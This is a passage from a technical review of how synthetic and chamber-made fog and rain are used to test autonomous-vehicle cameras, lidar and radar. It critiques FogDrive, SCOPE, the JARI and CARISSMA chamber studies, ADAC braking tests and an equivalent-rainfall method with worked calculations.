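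With a single β₀, both echoes in the comparison are proportional to i, so the object's brightness cancels out and whether a point remains depends only on its distance. In reality, though, a black coat would disappear at a shorter distance than a white van. At a visibility of 50 metres, a rough calculation with the published settings gives a distance limit in the simulation of 35 to 40 metres. This fits FogDrive, where the lidar detects almost nothing beyond about 36 metres in the densest fog.

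The program also never deletes a point for having too weak an echo. At 30 metres, only 2.7 per cent of the echo remains and a real receiver might miss it, but the program keeps the point in its exact position. Both simplifications make dark objects, such as pedestrians in dark clothes, too easy to detect in the simulated fog.

The published settings for FogDrive list a "backscatter" of 10⁻⁶ at every fog density. Under Hahner's formula, the backscatter coefficient β should rise as the fog thickens, reaching about 9 × 10⁻⁴ at a visibility of 50 metres. The value 10⁻⁶ matches Hahner's setting for the reflectivity of objects, so the label is probably wrong. If the label is right, the false echoes in the densest fog are about 900 times too weak.

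### Detectors trained on synthetic fog

Panwar and colleagues tested a camera detector, YOLOv8, on FogDrive. They used mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the detector misses objects or reports false ones. A detector trained and tested on clear images scored 0.692. In fog, the scores were:

| Visibility | Trained on clear images | Same detector, after haze removal | Trained on fog of the same density |
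|---|---|---|---|
| 165 m | 0.561 | 0.627 | 0.693 |
| 100 m | 0.459 | 0.557 | 0.716 |
| 50 m | 0.272 | 0.438 | 0.647 |

The haze-removal figures are for the dark channel prior, a method from 2009 that needs no training. Panwar and colleagues also fine-tuned a modern neural network on FogDrive to remove the fog. Its images were much closer to the clear originals, but they did not improve detection more than the older method did.

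Surprisingly, a detector trained and tested in fog with a visibility of 100 metres did better than one trained and tested in clear air. Panwar and colleagues point out that they labelled vehicles only up to 100 metres away, and that fog hides distracting background. The formula may also help the detector. It adds no camera noise, so even very faint differences in brightness remain. It also uses exact distances, so the haze changes sharply at the outline of every vehicle, whereas real fog blurs these edges.

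Mohamed and Huang's results suggest that detectors learn features specific to synthetic fog. They added fog to 270,000 clear images from the Waymo Open Dataset and trained detectors on the clear and foggy versions. The fog-trained detectors did better in synthetic fog but worse in real fog, so testing only in synthetic fog would have led to choosing the wrong detector for real fog. On 1,140 images of real fog, the detector trained on clear images scored 0.065, compared with 0.063 after training on one density of synthetic fog and 0.059 after training on several.

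All three scores are very low, partly because the real images came from a different region and camera. Hahner and colleagues avoided this problem by taking their clear training data and foggy test data from the same collection, Seeing Through Fog, recorded with the same lidar. They trained five lidar detectors with and without simulated fog and tested them in real dense fog. Training with simulated fog raised the scores for cars of medium difficulty by 1.0 to 4.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The detector that performed best in clear weather scored about 77 there. In dense fog, training with simulated fog raised its score from 46.0 to 47.4, but its score for pedestrians fell slightly.

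Synthetic fog can therefore help in training, but the gains are modest. Mohamed and Huang also tried training on synthetic fog first and then on real fog. At the usual learning rate, this was worse than training on real fog alone. With a learning rate ten times as high, the score was up to 0.012 higher than with real fog alone. However, the detector trained on real fog alone used the usual rate, so some of the gain may come from the higher learning rate.

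How realistic the fog looks seems to have little effect on a detector's results. Mohamed and Huang showed 22 people pairs of images with fog of the same density, one made with their own method and one with an older method. The participants judged the new fog more realistic 93 per cent of the time. But when the researchers used each kind of fog to prepare detectors for real fog, the results did not differ significantly.

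### Lidar and radar in FogDrive

Panwar and colleagues also tested lidar detectors, and detectors that combine lidar and cameras, within 40 metres of the car. Training on a mixture of fog densities gave the best score in five of six comparisons, but the differences were often only one or two percentage points. The researchers used the test scenes to choose which version of each detector to report, which inflates the scores and makes such small differences unreliable.

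FogDrive leaves the radar data unchanged, which is a reasonable approximation because fog hardly affects radar. It then tests whether radar can make up for what the other sensors lose in fog. Adding radar raised the combined score by about 0.010 in light fog, 0.013 in moderate fog and 0.008 in dense fog, so the benefit did not grow steadily as the fog thickened.

The experiment is weak evidence about radar's value in fog. The radar faces forwards and covers only 43 per cent of the labelled vehicles within range, which may have limited the gain. But the system with radar received 13 more rounds of training than the published schedule gives for the system without it, which could account for some of the improvement.

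### Where the simulated fog is too easy

The camera formula assumes daylight, but Panwar and colleagues also apply it to their night scenes, which make up half of FogDrive. At night, a pedestrian without a light may be visible only in the car's headlamps, whose light has to cross the fog in both directions, as it does for lidar. At 30 metres and a visibility of 50 metres, the camera receives 2.7 per cent of the clear-air signal, but the formula leaves 17 per cent. Headlamps also light up the fog directly in front of the camera, and other lamps have halos. The simulated fog therefore makes objects lit by the car itself much too easy to see.

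The formula also treats light that has bounced between droplets as a uniform grey veil, although some of that light comes from nearby parts of the scene and blurs the image. *SWEET* (Ben-Daoued, Duthon and Bernardin, 2023) compared the formula with a full simulation that follows millions of light paths as they scatter off droplets and surfaces. In a daytime street scene with a visibility of 20 metres, two pedestrians were invisible in the full simulation but partly visible with the formula. The researchers had no photograph of a matching real scene, but the full simulation closely agreed with Mitsuba, an independent program of the same type.

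Developers accept the simple formula mainly because it is fast. *Impacts of Fog Characteristics, Forward Illumination, and Warning Beacon Intensity Distribution* cites earlier work in which ray-tracing simulations closely matched measured light in fog once they traced at least 10 million rays. SWEET needed two to three seconds to trace that many on an older graphics card, while FogDrive's cameras together record 40 images a second. According to Ben-Daoued, Bernardin and Duthon (2024), in *A Comparative Review of the SWEET Simulator*, CARLA and CarMaker are among the simulators using simplified laws to run in real time. They also note that visibility in natural fog can fall to 10 metres. FogDrive's minimum is 50.

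For lidar, ignoring repeated scattering can make an object seem either harder or easier to detect than it is. Some light that droplets deflect slightly still reaches the object and returns, so the real echo may be stronger than the one calculated with e^(−2bd). Repeated scattering also prolongs the fog's echo, which can hide the object.

Hahner's formula, β = 0.046/V, also ignores the effect of droplet size on the fog's echo. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (Shinde, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) instead calculates β from typical mixtures of droplet sizes. Its value for strong fog is 0.020, compared with 0.0011 from the formula. The added false echoes lowered a detector's medium-difficulty scores for pedestrians and cyclists by about two points out of 100, while the score for cars rose slightly.

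The true gap between the two values of β is probably smaller. Shinde and colleagues give their strong fog a visibility of 40 metres, but their attenuation coefficient of 0.029 corresponds to about 103 metres. They also appear to have used a definition of backscatter that is 4π times larger than the one in the lidar equation. With both corrected, β is about 0.0016 when calculated from the droplet sizes and 0.00045 when calculated from the formula, so the formula would still make the fog's echo too weak by a factor of about 3.6.

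Finally, FogDrive's fog is uniform, but real fog often drifts in banks. Suppose b averages 0.06 across a scene, but is 0.02 on the left and 0.10 on the right. At 30 metres, objects on the left keep 55 per cent of their contrast and those on the right 5 per cent, compared with 17 per cent in uniform fog. Average contrast is higher in the patchy fog, but a pedestrian on the right is much harder to detect. Uniform fog also cannot test how a car responds when it drives from clear air into a fog bank, as happened in some of the Tesla crashes.

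Developers still use Hahner's program. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026), for example, applies it at visibilities of 30, 50 and 75 metres. In November, Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues published a simulator that is a possible successor in *Fog-FWL* (2026). It places drifting plumes of fog in CARLA scenes, tracks light as it scatters repeatedly and models a receiver that counts individual photons.

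Ikeda and colleagues also recorded real cars 10 to 20 metres away behind patches of machine-made fog. In their hardest recordings, the strongest echo came from the object for only 12 per cent of the rays aimed at it. With Hahner's published settings, every ray aimed at a car at that distance would still have detected it, even in fog as dense as FogDrive's densest. The comparison is rough because the lidars differ. Ikeda and colleagues have not yet reported whether detectors trained on their simulated fog do better in the real fog.

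### SCOPE: fog for vehicles that share what they detect

*SCOPE* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2024), an earlier CARLA dataset, applies synthetic weather to collective perception, in which vehicles and roadside sensors exchange data so that each can detect more than it could alone. It contains 44 simulated scenarios with up to 24 cooperating vehicles and roadside units. Its 17,600 frames are far fewer than FogDrive's, but it includes pedestrians and cyclists. Some scenarios take place in virtual copies of streets in Karlsruhe and Tübingen. The dataset does not include radar data.

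SCOPE uses the same formula as FogDrive for camera fog. For lidar fog, it uses a statistical model that randomly alters points. It also simulates three levels of rain, from 10 to 40 millimetres an hour, with a model that traces laser beams through virtual drops.

Gamerdinger and colleagues modelled the lidar itself more carefully. They criticise CARLA's standard lidar for ignoring the surface's material and the angle at which the beam hits it, and for using beams that do not widen with distance. They replaced it with models based on six months of outdoor measurements with real sensors. FogDrive uses the standard lidar, so black and white cars return equally strong echoes even before the program adds fog.

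SCOPE's fog densities are harder to interpret. Gamerdinger and colleagues give them as 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 per cubic micrometre. If these are numbers of droplets, they are impossible, because even at the lowest density, droplets 10 micrometres across would fill more than five times the available space. If they are attenuation coefficients per metre, the visibilities would be about 300, 150 and 60 metres. The dataset does not combine fog with night, a combination Gamerdinger and colleagues consider less likely. This avoids the error with headlamps but leaves the more dangerous case untested.

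Sharing data between cars could help greatly in fog. At a visibility of 50 metres, a car 60 metres from a pedestrian receives 2.7 per cent of the clear-air contrast, while a car 20 metres away from them receives 30 per cent and can warn the first. Gamerdinger and colleagues defined a benchmark for cars that share data, but they did not report any detector results or compare their simulated fog with real fog. The camera formula may also overstate the benefit, because the nearer car can have the worse view in patchy fog.

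## Fog chambers with real sensors and measured scenes

The fog in FogDrive and SCOPE is simulated. In a fog chamber, engineers fill a hall or tunnel with artificial fog and test real sensors in it, so they don't need a program to predict how the droplets scatter light. Unlike on a road, they know where every object stands and how dense the fog is, and they can recreate almost the same conditions a month later. But the fog is still artificial, and the walls limit the size of the scene.

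### Making fog and measuring it

The chamber built for *SynFog* (2024), a dataset of synthetic fog, is a glass box only 1.5 metres long. A ceramic atomiser vibrates 1.7 million times a second to turn water into mist, and two fans spread it evenly. The researchers recreated the box, with its lights, objects and camera, in the graphics program Blender. They then photographed the real fog every second as it cleared and compared the photos with simulated images of fog at the same density. A simulation that fails this comparison is unlikely to do better on a road, but passing shows only that it matches the fog in the box.

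Cerema, a French public research body, runs a much larger chamber in Clermont-Ferrand. It is 30 metres long, and a transmissometer monitors the fog. This instrument sends light over a known distance L and measures the share T that arrives. Since T = e^(−bL), the visibility is

V = L · ln(0.05)/ln(T)

If 74 per cent of the light survives a 10-metre path, the visibility is 100 metres. According to *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020), Cerema's transmissometer covers visibilities from 5 to 1,000 metres and takes a reading every second. A second instrument measures droplet sizes once a minute.

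Operators can get a chosen fog density in two ways. They can hold the fog steady by adding more whenever the transmissometer shows it thinning, as Cerema does in *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (2019). Or they can fill the chamber and record while the fog clears. One clearing run covers many densities, but each lasts only briefly.

### The JARI benchmark and its digital twin

The Japan Automobile Research Institute (JARI) has a chamber 200 metres long and 15 metres wide. *A Multi-Modal Benchmark for Long-Range Depth Evaluation in Adverse Weather Conditions* (Walz, Ramazzina and colleagues, 2025) used it to test how well sensors measure distance in fog and rain. The researchers set up motorway and roadworks scenes with cars, mannequins and lost cargo. Their test vehicle carried a lidar and three pairs of cameras but no radar.

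The researchers first made a digital twin of the scenes in clear air with a surveyor's laser scanner. Each scan took about five minutes and recorded about 157 million points. They combined scans from several positions to capture surfaces that a single scan would miss. According to the scanner's specifications, its measurement of a point 200 metres away can be off by about 3 millimetres in distance and 8 millimetres sideways. They then aligned the vehicle's sensors with the scan.

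Walz and colleagues used this twin to look up the true distance of whatever each pixel shows, not to simulate fog. It contains shapes and positions but no weather. Road datasets usually take that distance from the car's own lidar, which is unreliable in fog. The scan was finished before the fog came in, so it stays correct even for a mannequin that no sensor can detect, as long as nothing in the scene moves.

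After filling the chamber, the team waited 30 minutes for the fog to become uniform. They recorded at steady visibilities of 20, 40, 60 and 80 metres, then at 100, 150 and 200 metres as the fog cleared. They also recorded rain of 30, 50 and 80 millimetres an hour. The benchmark has 660 samples, including day, night and clear-air recordings.

The researchers compared eight methods of estimating distance. The table gives the mean error in metres for five of them, measured with the chamber lights on.

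| Method | Clear | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single colour camera | 13.1 | 22.2 | 21.7 |
| Pair of colour cameras | 5.1 | 8.3 | 16.0 |
| Lidar and colour camera | 2.8 | 11.3 | 36.1 |
| Pair of gated cameras | 2.4 | 3.4 | 5.4 |
| Gated cameras and light-sensitive colour cameras | 1.7 | 3.2 | 14.1 |

The lidar method uses a neural network to fill the gaps between lidar points. It was among the best methods in clear air, but its error was 13 times as large in fog, where it ranked among the worst. The network could not distinguish droplet echoes from object echoes.

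A gated camera avoids most of these echoes by firing a laser flash and opening its shutter after a delay. Light from an object 100 metres away takes 667 nanoseconds to return, while light from fog in the first 10 metres takes at most 67. The flash lasts no more than 370 nanoseconds, so a shutter that opens after 600 nanoseconds misses the light from the nearby fog. The gated pair did about as well with the lights off, with a mean error of 4.9 metres in fog.

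The ranking needs some caution because Walz also led the development of the winning method, and the team fine-tuned all eight methods on a dataset made for that one. The fog scores also include pixels where an ordinary camera could see nothing. At a visibility of 20 metres, an object 100 metres away keeps less than a millionth of its contrast, so the software has to guess. The team had added fog chamber recordings to the training data, and a network that has learned what a chamber looks like can guess where the walls are, but that would not help it on an open road.

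Walz and colleagues' averages do not support their claim that rain harmed the lidar methods considerably less than the single-camera methods. By day, rain added 8.5 metres to the error of the lidar with a colour camera and 9.1 metres to that of the colour camera alone. With the light-sensitive camera, rain added more error to the lidar method (9.3 metres) than to the camera alone (7.9 metres).

The benchmark shows that fog is still a problem for newer equipment. Ritter (2025), a co-author of the benchmark, told a lidar conference that conventional sensors had degraded strongly in fog in tests in 2016 and still did in 2024.

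In an earlier benchmark, *Pixel-Accurate Depth Evaluation in Realistic Driving Scenarios*, Gruber, Bijelic and colleagues (2019) reached similar conclusions over a much shorter distance. They set up four street scenes in Cerema's chamber and scanned them with the same model of laser scanner. They let the fog clear three times and took samples at 17 visibilities, from 20 to 100 metres in steps of 5. With clear air and two levels of rain, by day and at night, they collected 1,600 samples in total.

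Between clear air and a visibility of 50 metres, the mean error of a neural network using two cameras grew by only 0.45 metres, compared with 2.47 metres for lidar combined with a camera and 5.17 metres for lidar alone. The camera pair's apparent robustness was tested only on objects within about 30 metres. In JARI's chamber, fog tripled the mean error of the colour camera pair. The two results are not directly comparable, because the JARI average includes fog with visibilities of 20 and 40 metres, and Walz and colleagues found that camera pairs did much worse only in the densest fog.

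### Pedestrians in the CARISSMA hall

The JARI errors are averages over whole images, but two studies in the indoor hall at CARISSMA, the institute behind TWICE, examined pedestrians specifically.

Fadl, Schön and colleagues (2025), in *Environment Setup and Model Benchmark of the MuFoRa Dataset*, placed a pedestrian dummy, a car and a calibration ball at ten distances from 5 to 50 metres. They recorded these targets with cameras and lidar in dry air under three kinds of lighting, and in rain of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 millimetres an hour. They also filled the hall with fog until visibility fell to about 8 metres, then recorded for roughly ten minutes as it rose to 100 metres. The dataset has 90 sequences: 30 in dry air, 50 in rain and 10 in fog.

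They then ran two ready-made image detectors, YOLO11 and DETR, on a selection of the images. These are the detectors' confidence scores for the pedestrian, from 0 to 1. Scores below 0.5 counted as no detection.

| Condition | Distance | YOLO11 | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 50 m | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Rain, 80 mm/h | 40 m | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Rain, 80 mm/h | 50 m | none | 0.83 |
| Rain, 100 mm/h | 40 m | none | 0.87 |
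| Fog, visibility 100 m | 20 m | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Fog, visibility 30 m | 10 m | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Fog, visibility 10 m | 10 m | 0.83 | 0.98 |

DETR still found the dummy in rain where YOLO11 missed it. But a confidence score is the detector's estimate of how likely it is to be right, and DETR may simply give higher scores. Fadl and colleagues did not count false detections and recommend using more measures.

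The last row is surprising because both detectors' confidence was almost as high at a visibility of 10 metres as at 30 metres. By definition, a dark object 10 metres away keeps only 5 per cent of its contrast when visibility is 10 metres. The detectors may work well on faint images, or the fog between the camera and the dummy may have been thinner than the fog at the measuring device, which samples only one spot in the hall.

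The other study, *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (Weihmayr, Sezgin and colleagues, 2024), tested radar and lidar on a dummy placed at eight distances from 3 to 44 metres. Each recording lasted five seconds, and the conditions were rain of 16 and 98 millimetres an hour, fog with visibilities of 6 and 20 metres, and clear air. The lidar had to return an average of at least 10 points from the dummy to count as detecting it, while one point was enough for the radar.

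Fog impaired the lidar far more than the radar. The researchers recorded each condition without the dummy and used those recordings to correct the lidar counts for false points from drops. A car on the road cannot make this correction, so the corrected counts may be too favourable to lidar.

Weihmayr and colleagues wanted to predict how far away a given sensor can detect a pedestrian in a given rain or fog. They began with a standard formula for how much signal the air and drops absorb or scatter. They then multiplied this loss by coefficients fitted to their measurements to account for everything else, such as drops on the sensor. They report that the resulting model, the Weather Filter, predicts detection range better than the standard formula. However, they describe no separate measurements for this comparison, and a model with fitted coefficients will normally match the data used to fit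 it better than one without.

The lidar coefficient for fog was 0.199, which would mean that fog weakened the signal only a fifth as much as theory predicts. An error in the published formula may explain this. For a loss of γ decibels per kilometre, the signal from an object R metres away should be multiplied by 10^(−2γR/10,000) over the round trip. The published formula has 10^(−γR/1,000), an exponent five times too large, and a coefficient of 0.199 cancels this error almost exactly. At a visibility of 20 metres, the published formula and settings give a lidar range of about 7 metres without the coefficient and 22 metres with it.

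If the researchers used the formula as published, standard theory fits their fog data. The lidar coefficient for rain, which the paper gives as both 1.063 and 1.163, would then mean that rain weakened the signal five to six times as much as the drops in the air can explain. Water on the lidar or on the dummy might account for the rest, and the researchers set out to capture effects of this kind.

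### ADAC's emergency braking tests

Whole cars can also drive through a chamber. In 2026 the German motoring club ADAC tested the automatic emergency braking of six cars in the engineering company AVL's weather hall in Roding, Bavaria. The cars drove at 30 kilometres an hour towards a stationary dummy car or an adult pedestrian dummy crossing the road. ADAC repeated each run several times, according to *ADAC Tests Emergency Braking Assist Systems in Rain and Fog*, an account by 4activeSystems, which supplied the dummies. The conditions included heavy rain, dense fog and a lamp that imitated low sun shining through fog.

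No car completed every scenario without a fault. Avto-magazin's *Megla in dež razkrivata nevarno slabost sodobnih avtomobilov* (2026), an article in a Slovenian car magazine, describes the results of four:

- The Mercedes-Benz CLA did best and avoided collisions even in dense fog. In one run, though, it began to brake for the crossing pedestrian and then stopped braking for no apparent reason.
- The Nio EL6, which has radar as well as a camera, was satisfactory overall. It reacted too little or not at all when visibility was below 20 metres.
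- The Tesla, which relies on cameras alone, had no trouble in rain or light fog. In harder conditions it detected the obstacle or warned the driver but did not brake.
- The BYD had weaknesses in almost all conditions and practically stopped reacting in heavy rain and dense fog. It did not warn the driver that the system was no longer working.

Radar helps only if the software acts on it, as the Nio's result illustrates. Fog with a visibility of 20 metres hardly weakens a radar signal over such short distances, so the Nio's radar probably received an echo from the dummy car. The software may brake only if the camera also detects the object.

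These are pass-or-fail results for complete cars, which neither the JARI benchmark nor the CARISSMA studies provide, but they apply to a low speed. With the braking assumed in the earlier dry-road example, a car stops in about 9 metres from 30 kilometres an hour and about 21 metres from 50. At a visibility of 20 metres, an object keeps about a quarter of its contrast at 9 metres but only 4 per cent at 21 metres, so a car that passes at 30 kilometres an hour could easily fail at 50.

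To attribute a failure to fog, testers also need to repeat the run in clear air. ntv's *ADAC testet Notbremsassistenten* (2026) reports on a separate ADAC test in October 2026, again with six cars, in which emergency braking systems had trouble with pedestrians in reflective clothing at night, even without fog or rain.

AVL also has a digital twin of the hall in which engineers can repeat the hall's tests with simulated weather, according to a summary of the conference talk *How to develop validated sensor models in adverse weather conditions?* (ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle Technology Conference, 2025). The summary gives no results comparing the twin with the hall.

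### How closely chamber fog resembles natural fog

Cerema can make two kinds of fog. *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019) reports mean droplet diameters of 2 micrometres for radiation fog, which forms when the ground cools at night, and 6 micrometres for advection fog, which forms when moist air drifts over a cold surface. JARI's droplets measure 7.5 micrometres. These sizes are plausible because natural fog droplets range from under one micrometre to several tens of micrometres across. But a mean does not describe the full distribution of sizes, and a few large droplets can hold much of the water.

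Droplet size hardly matters for an ordinary camera once the visibility is right, but it matters more for other sensors. At a visibility of 100 metres, fog made only of 2-micrometre droplets contains 0.02 grams of water per cubic metre, a fifth as much as fog made of 10-micrometre droplets. Radar loss depends on the amount of water, so the finer fog weakens radar signals even less. Thermal cameras work at wavelengths of around 10 micrometres, and droplets much smaller than that barely affect them. A thermal camera could therefore do very well in the finer chamber fog and much worse in natural fog of the same visibility.

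The chamber studies at JARI and CARISSMA did not compare their artificial fog with natural fog. Weihmayr and colleagues argue that repeatability matters more than any difference between artificial and natural weather. That is reasonable for comparing two sensors, but not for predicting how either will perform on a road. Fadl and colleagues point out that their hall has no wind or dust, and suggest comparing indoor and outdoor data in future work.

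The ScatterNeRF collection, listed in Princeton's *Adverse Weather Driving Datasets*, has 2,678 images of natural fog and 903 of chamber fog. These provide some of the material for comparing the two, but they show different scenes. *Qualification of the PAVIN Fog and Rain Platform and Its Digital Twin* (Segonne and Duthon, 2023) used a pedestrian detector to assess both Cerema's chamber and a simulated copy of it. Such a study can show that simulated fog affects a detector in the same way as chamber fog, but natural fog would need a separate comparison.

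The density of chamber fog also varies during a test. In CARISSMA's hall, the fog drifts and thins where it touches the cold floor and walls, so Fadl and colleagues advise averaging over at least 30 seconds. In the radar and lidar study, a nominal visibility of 20 metres varied between 17 and 23. An object 15 metres away keeps 7 per cent of its contrast when visibility is 17 metres and 14 per cent when it is 23, and its lidar echo is four times as strong in the thinner fog. Five-second recordings can easily differ because the fog's density has changed between them. Artificial rain can be uneven too. *LIBRE* (2020), a comparison of lidars, reports that one lidar tested at JARI detected the sprinkler water as separate pillars.

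Waiting half an hour for the fog to settle, as at JARI, makes the measurements easier to repeat. But the settled fog lacks the banks and gaps of natural fog, a limitation it shares with FogDrive's uniform fog.

The chamber's length is harder to overcome. In a 30-metre chamber with a visibility of 100 metres, even the farthest object keeps 41 per cent of its contrast, so moderate fog hardly tests the sensors. If engineers thicken the fog to a visibility of 40 metres, a pedestrian 30 metres away keeps 11 per cent, the same as one 150 metres away at a visibility of 200 metres. But the nearer pedestrian appears five times as tall in the image. Even without fog, the lidar echo from a surface that fills the beam is 25 times as strong at 30 metres as at 150. The denser fog also returns stronger false echoes. A short chamber therefore cannot reproduce a long view through thin fog, which is what a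 car meets at motorway speeds.

JARI's 200-metre chamber largely solves this problem, but its artificial daylight is weak. Walz and colleagues used 200 and 800 lux for their daytime recordings, about as bright as an office, whereas a foggy day outdoors often reaches several thousand lux. The cameras therefore received less light than they would have outside, and the lidar had no sunlight to interfere with its echoes.

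## Judging artificial rain by its effect on perception

Researchers at JARI and CARISSMA described the rain in their chambers in millimetres an hour, the depth of water that would collect on level ground each hour. Most rain simulators use the same unit. But cameras and lidars respond to the drops in the air, and the same depth of water can fall as many small drops or a few large ones. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to determine which natural rain a patch of artificial rain can stand in for.

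### What millimetres an hour leaves out

Suppose that every drop has the diameter D and falls at the speed v. For a rain intensity R, the attenuation coefficient is then

b = 3R/(Dv)

Rain with the same gauge reading can reduce visibility by very different amounts, depending on drop size. In rain of 10 millimetres an hour, drops half a millimetre wide fall at about 1.9 metres a second. They give an extinction coefficient, b, of 0.0086 per metre and a visibility of about 350 metres. At the same rainfall rate, drops 2 millimetres wide fall at about 5.7 metres a second, and visibility is about 4 kilometres.

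Fall speed also affects b on its own. If drops from a nozzle fall at half their natural speed, the air has to hold twice as many to fill the gauge at the same rate, so b doubles. Nozzles also water some spots more than others, so one gauge cannot measure the rain along the whole path between a sensor and its target.

The setting on the equipment is even less reliable. Xia and colleagues cite measurements by ROADVIEW, a European research project. At CARISSMA's outdoor rain system, settings of 10, 25 and 50 millimetres an hour produced averages of 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2, so a developer who reports a pass at 50 may have tested at 31. In Cerema's chamber, a setting of 17 millimetres an hour produced 19, but a setting of 175 produced only 139.

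Xia and colleagues also cite lidar tests by Montalban and colleagues in Cerema's chamber. The number of points on the target fell as the rain grew heavier, but partly recovered at 120 millimetres an hour. Montalban and colleagues attributed the recovery to a change of nozzles, which altered the size and spread of the drops.

### Drop size distributions

In the summer of 1946, Marshall and Palmer (1948), in *The Distribution of Raindrops with Size*, recorded raindrops in Ottawa on dyed filter paper. They counted the drops of each size at four intensities between 1 and 23 millimetres an hour. Their results fit a simple formula that rain simulators still use:

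N(D) = N₀ · e^(−ΛD)

N(D) is the number of drops of diameter D in each cubic metre of air, per millimetre of diameter. N₀ is a constant, 8,000 per cubic metre per millimetre. Λ determines how quickly the number falls as the drops get larger. It depends on the intensity R in millimetres an hour:

Λ = 4.1 · R^(−0.21) per millimetre

At 1 millimetre an hour, the formula gives about 2,000 drops per cubic metre, about 30 of them wider than 1 millimetre. At 10 millimetres an hour, it gives about 3,200 drops, about 250 of them wider than 1 millimetre. Adding up the light that the drops remove at the higher rate gives a b of about 0.0016 per metre and a visibility of almost 2 kilometres.

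Marshall and Palmer's formula describes average rain. Showers from tall storm clouds often contain larger drops than steady rain of the same intensity from flat cloud layers. Some newer simulators therefore fit a more flexible curve, the gamma distribution, to local measurements. *GSRAIN* (Wang, Zhang and Chen, 2026) does this for a program that adds rain to virtual street scenes. For rain falling at 8.5 millimetres an hour, it uses 1,190 drops per cubic metre with an average diameter of 0.8 millimetres. Marshall and Palmer's formula gives about 3,100 drops with an average diameter of 0.4 millimetres, but also about eight times as many drops wider than 2 millimetres as *GSRAIN* uses.

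Some of the difference may come from the instruments, because modern laser counters miss the smallest drops. Even so, two simulators set to the same intensity can produce quite different rain.

### Equivalent rainfall

Xia and colleagues worked in a test facility, which they do not name, with a single lane and overhead nozzles. They used its "drizzle" setting and studied an area 2.4 metres wide and 7.2 metres long under three nozzles. Their method compares the drops, and then the lidar data, with natural rain:

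1. They measured the rain at 45 points, nine along each of five parallel paths. At each point, a laser instrument called a disdrometer sorted the drops into 32 classes of diameter and 32 of speed.
2. They compared each point with natural rain of nearly the same intensity. The natural samples came from a year of measurements in Zhengzhou, China, which yielded more than 10,000 one-minute samples of up to 20 millimetres an hour. The closer the match in drop sizes and speeds, the higher the point's realism score, up to a maximum of 1.
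3. They averaged the intensity along each path, giving more weight to points with higher scores. The result is the path's equivalent rainfall. For example, a point with 20 millimetres an hour and a score of 0.2 and another with 10 millimetres an hour and a score of 0.6 give 12.5, where a plain average would give 15.
4. They calculated the standard error of this average and widened it if the realism scores were low.
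5. They aimed a lidar at a dummy 20 metres away and recorded the number of points on it and their average reflectivity. They compared these with RainSense, a collection of 728 recordings in natural rain that includes the same lidar model and a dummy at the same distance. If the results fell outside the natural range, they widened the error again.
6. They compared the whole path with natural rain of the equivalent intensity to get a final realism score.

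The results for the five paths, and for a sixth between Paths IV and V, were:

| Path | Plain average (mm/h) | Equivalent rainfall (mm/h) | Realism score | Lidar results compared with natural rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 10.96 | 8.40 ± 0.95 | 0.49 | Too many points |
| II | 15.84 | 13.19 ± 1.75 | 0.23 | Near or below the bottom of the range |
| III | 15.18 | 13.03 ± 1.55 | 0.25 | Near or below the bottom of the range |
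| IV | 11.31 | 11.54 ± 0.31 | 0.43 | Closer to the range |
| V | 6.41 | 5.48 ± 0.87 | 0.69 | Far too many points |
| VI | 8.86 | 8.28 ± 0.34 | 0.46 | Closer to the range |

On Path II, the plain average is 15.8 millimetres an hour, which is moderate rain. Drops tended to be less natural at the wetter points, so those points get less weight and the equivalent rainfall is 13.2. The low realism and the lidar results together raise the standard error from 0.57 to 1.75. Xia and colleagues recommend Paths IV and VI, which have the smallest errors and moderate realism scores.

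The word "equivalent" is misleading, because the lidar results affect only the margin of error, not the rainfall figure. On Paths II and III, the lidar readings were near or below the lowest that Xia and colleagues would expect in natural rain of 13 millimetres an hour. This suggests that the artificial rain affected the lidar as much as a heavier natural rain would, possibly because it contained many small, slow drops. Yet the weighting lowered the rainfall figure from almost 16 to 13. A developer who wants to match the effect on a lidar could instead look up the natural rainfall intensity that gives the same readings.

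Path V is more likely to cause false confidence. Its drops resemble natural rain most closely, but the lidar received many more points from the dummy than it would in natural rain of 5.5 millimetres an hour. A system could pass a test on Path V and still fail in natural rain of that intensity.

A target 20 metres away is also too close for a demanding comparison. By Marshall and Palmer's formula, rain of 10 millimetres an hour weakens the echo from that distance by only about 6 per cent, so quite different rains could give similar readings. Choe and colleagues, whose tests Xia and colleagues cite, found that the number of lidar points hardly depended on rain intensity. RainSense also has a dummy at 40 metres, which would have made a better test.

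The margins of error also look too small. The intensity along Path IV has a standard deviation of about 1.9 millimetres an hour. With nine measured points, the standard error should be about 0.6, but Xia and colleagues report 0.18. They may have counted interpolated points as separate measurements. They then widen 0.18 to a margin of 0.31, and widening the larger standard error by the same factor would give about 1.1. They also interpolated the drops on Path VI from Paths IV and V instead of measuring them, which smooths out some of the variation.

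The method is still far more informative than calling the rain "drizzle", and it can help engineers choose where to place a target. But Xia and colleagues tried it at only one setting, in one facility and with one lidar. They did not check whether a perception system gets the same test result on the recommended paths as in natural rain.

### Rain in camera images

How a falling drop looks in an image depends on the camera's exposure time. A drop falling at speed v leaves a streak of length vT during an exposure of length T. A drop 1 millimetre wide falls at about 3.4 metres a second, so an exposure of 2 milliseconds gives a streak about 7 millimetres long. Wang and colleagues set the streak's opacity to D/(vT), where D is the drop's diameter, which gives 15 per cent here. They assume an exposure of 50 milliseconds for their own images, which gives a 17-centimetre streak with an opacity of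 0.6 per cent. A camera that takes 30 images a second, like the one in TWICE, cannot expose each image for that long, so its streaks would be shorter and easier to see.

Most drops are too far away to leave a visible streak. In the TWICE camera, a 1-millimetre drop is narrower than a pixel beyond about 1.7 metres. Halder, Lalonde and de Charette (2019), in *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain*, calculated that only 1.24 per cent of the drops cover a pixel or more at 50 millimetres an hour. The others form a thin veil, which they draw with almost the same formula as fog. The share of an object's light that gets through is

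e^(−0.312 · R^0.67 · d)

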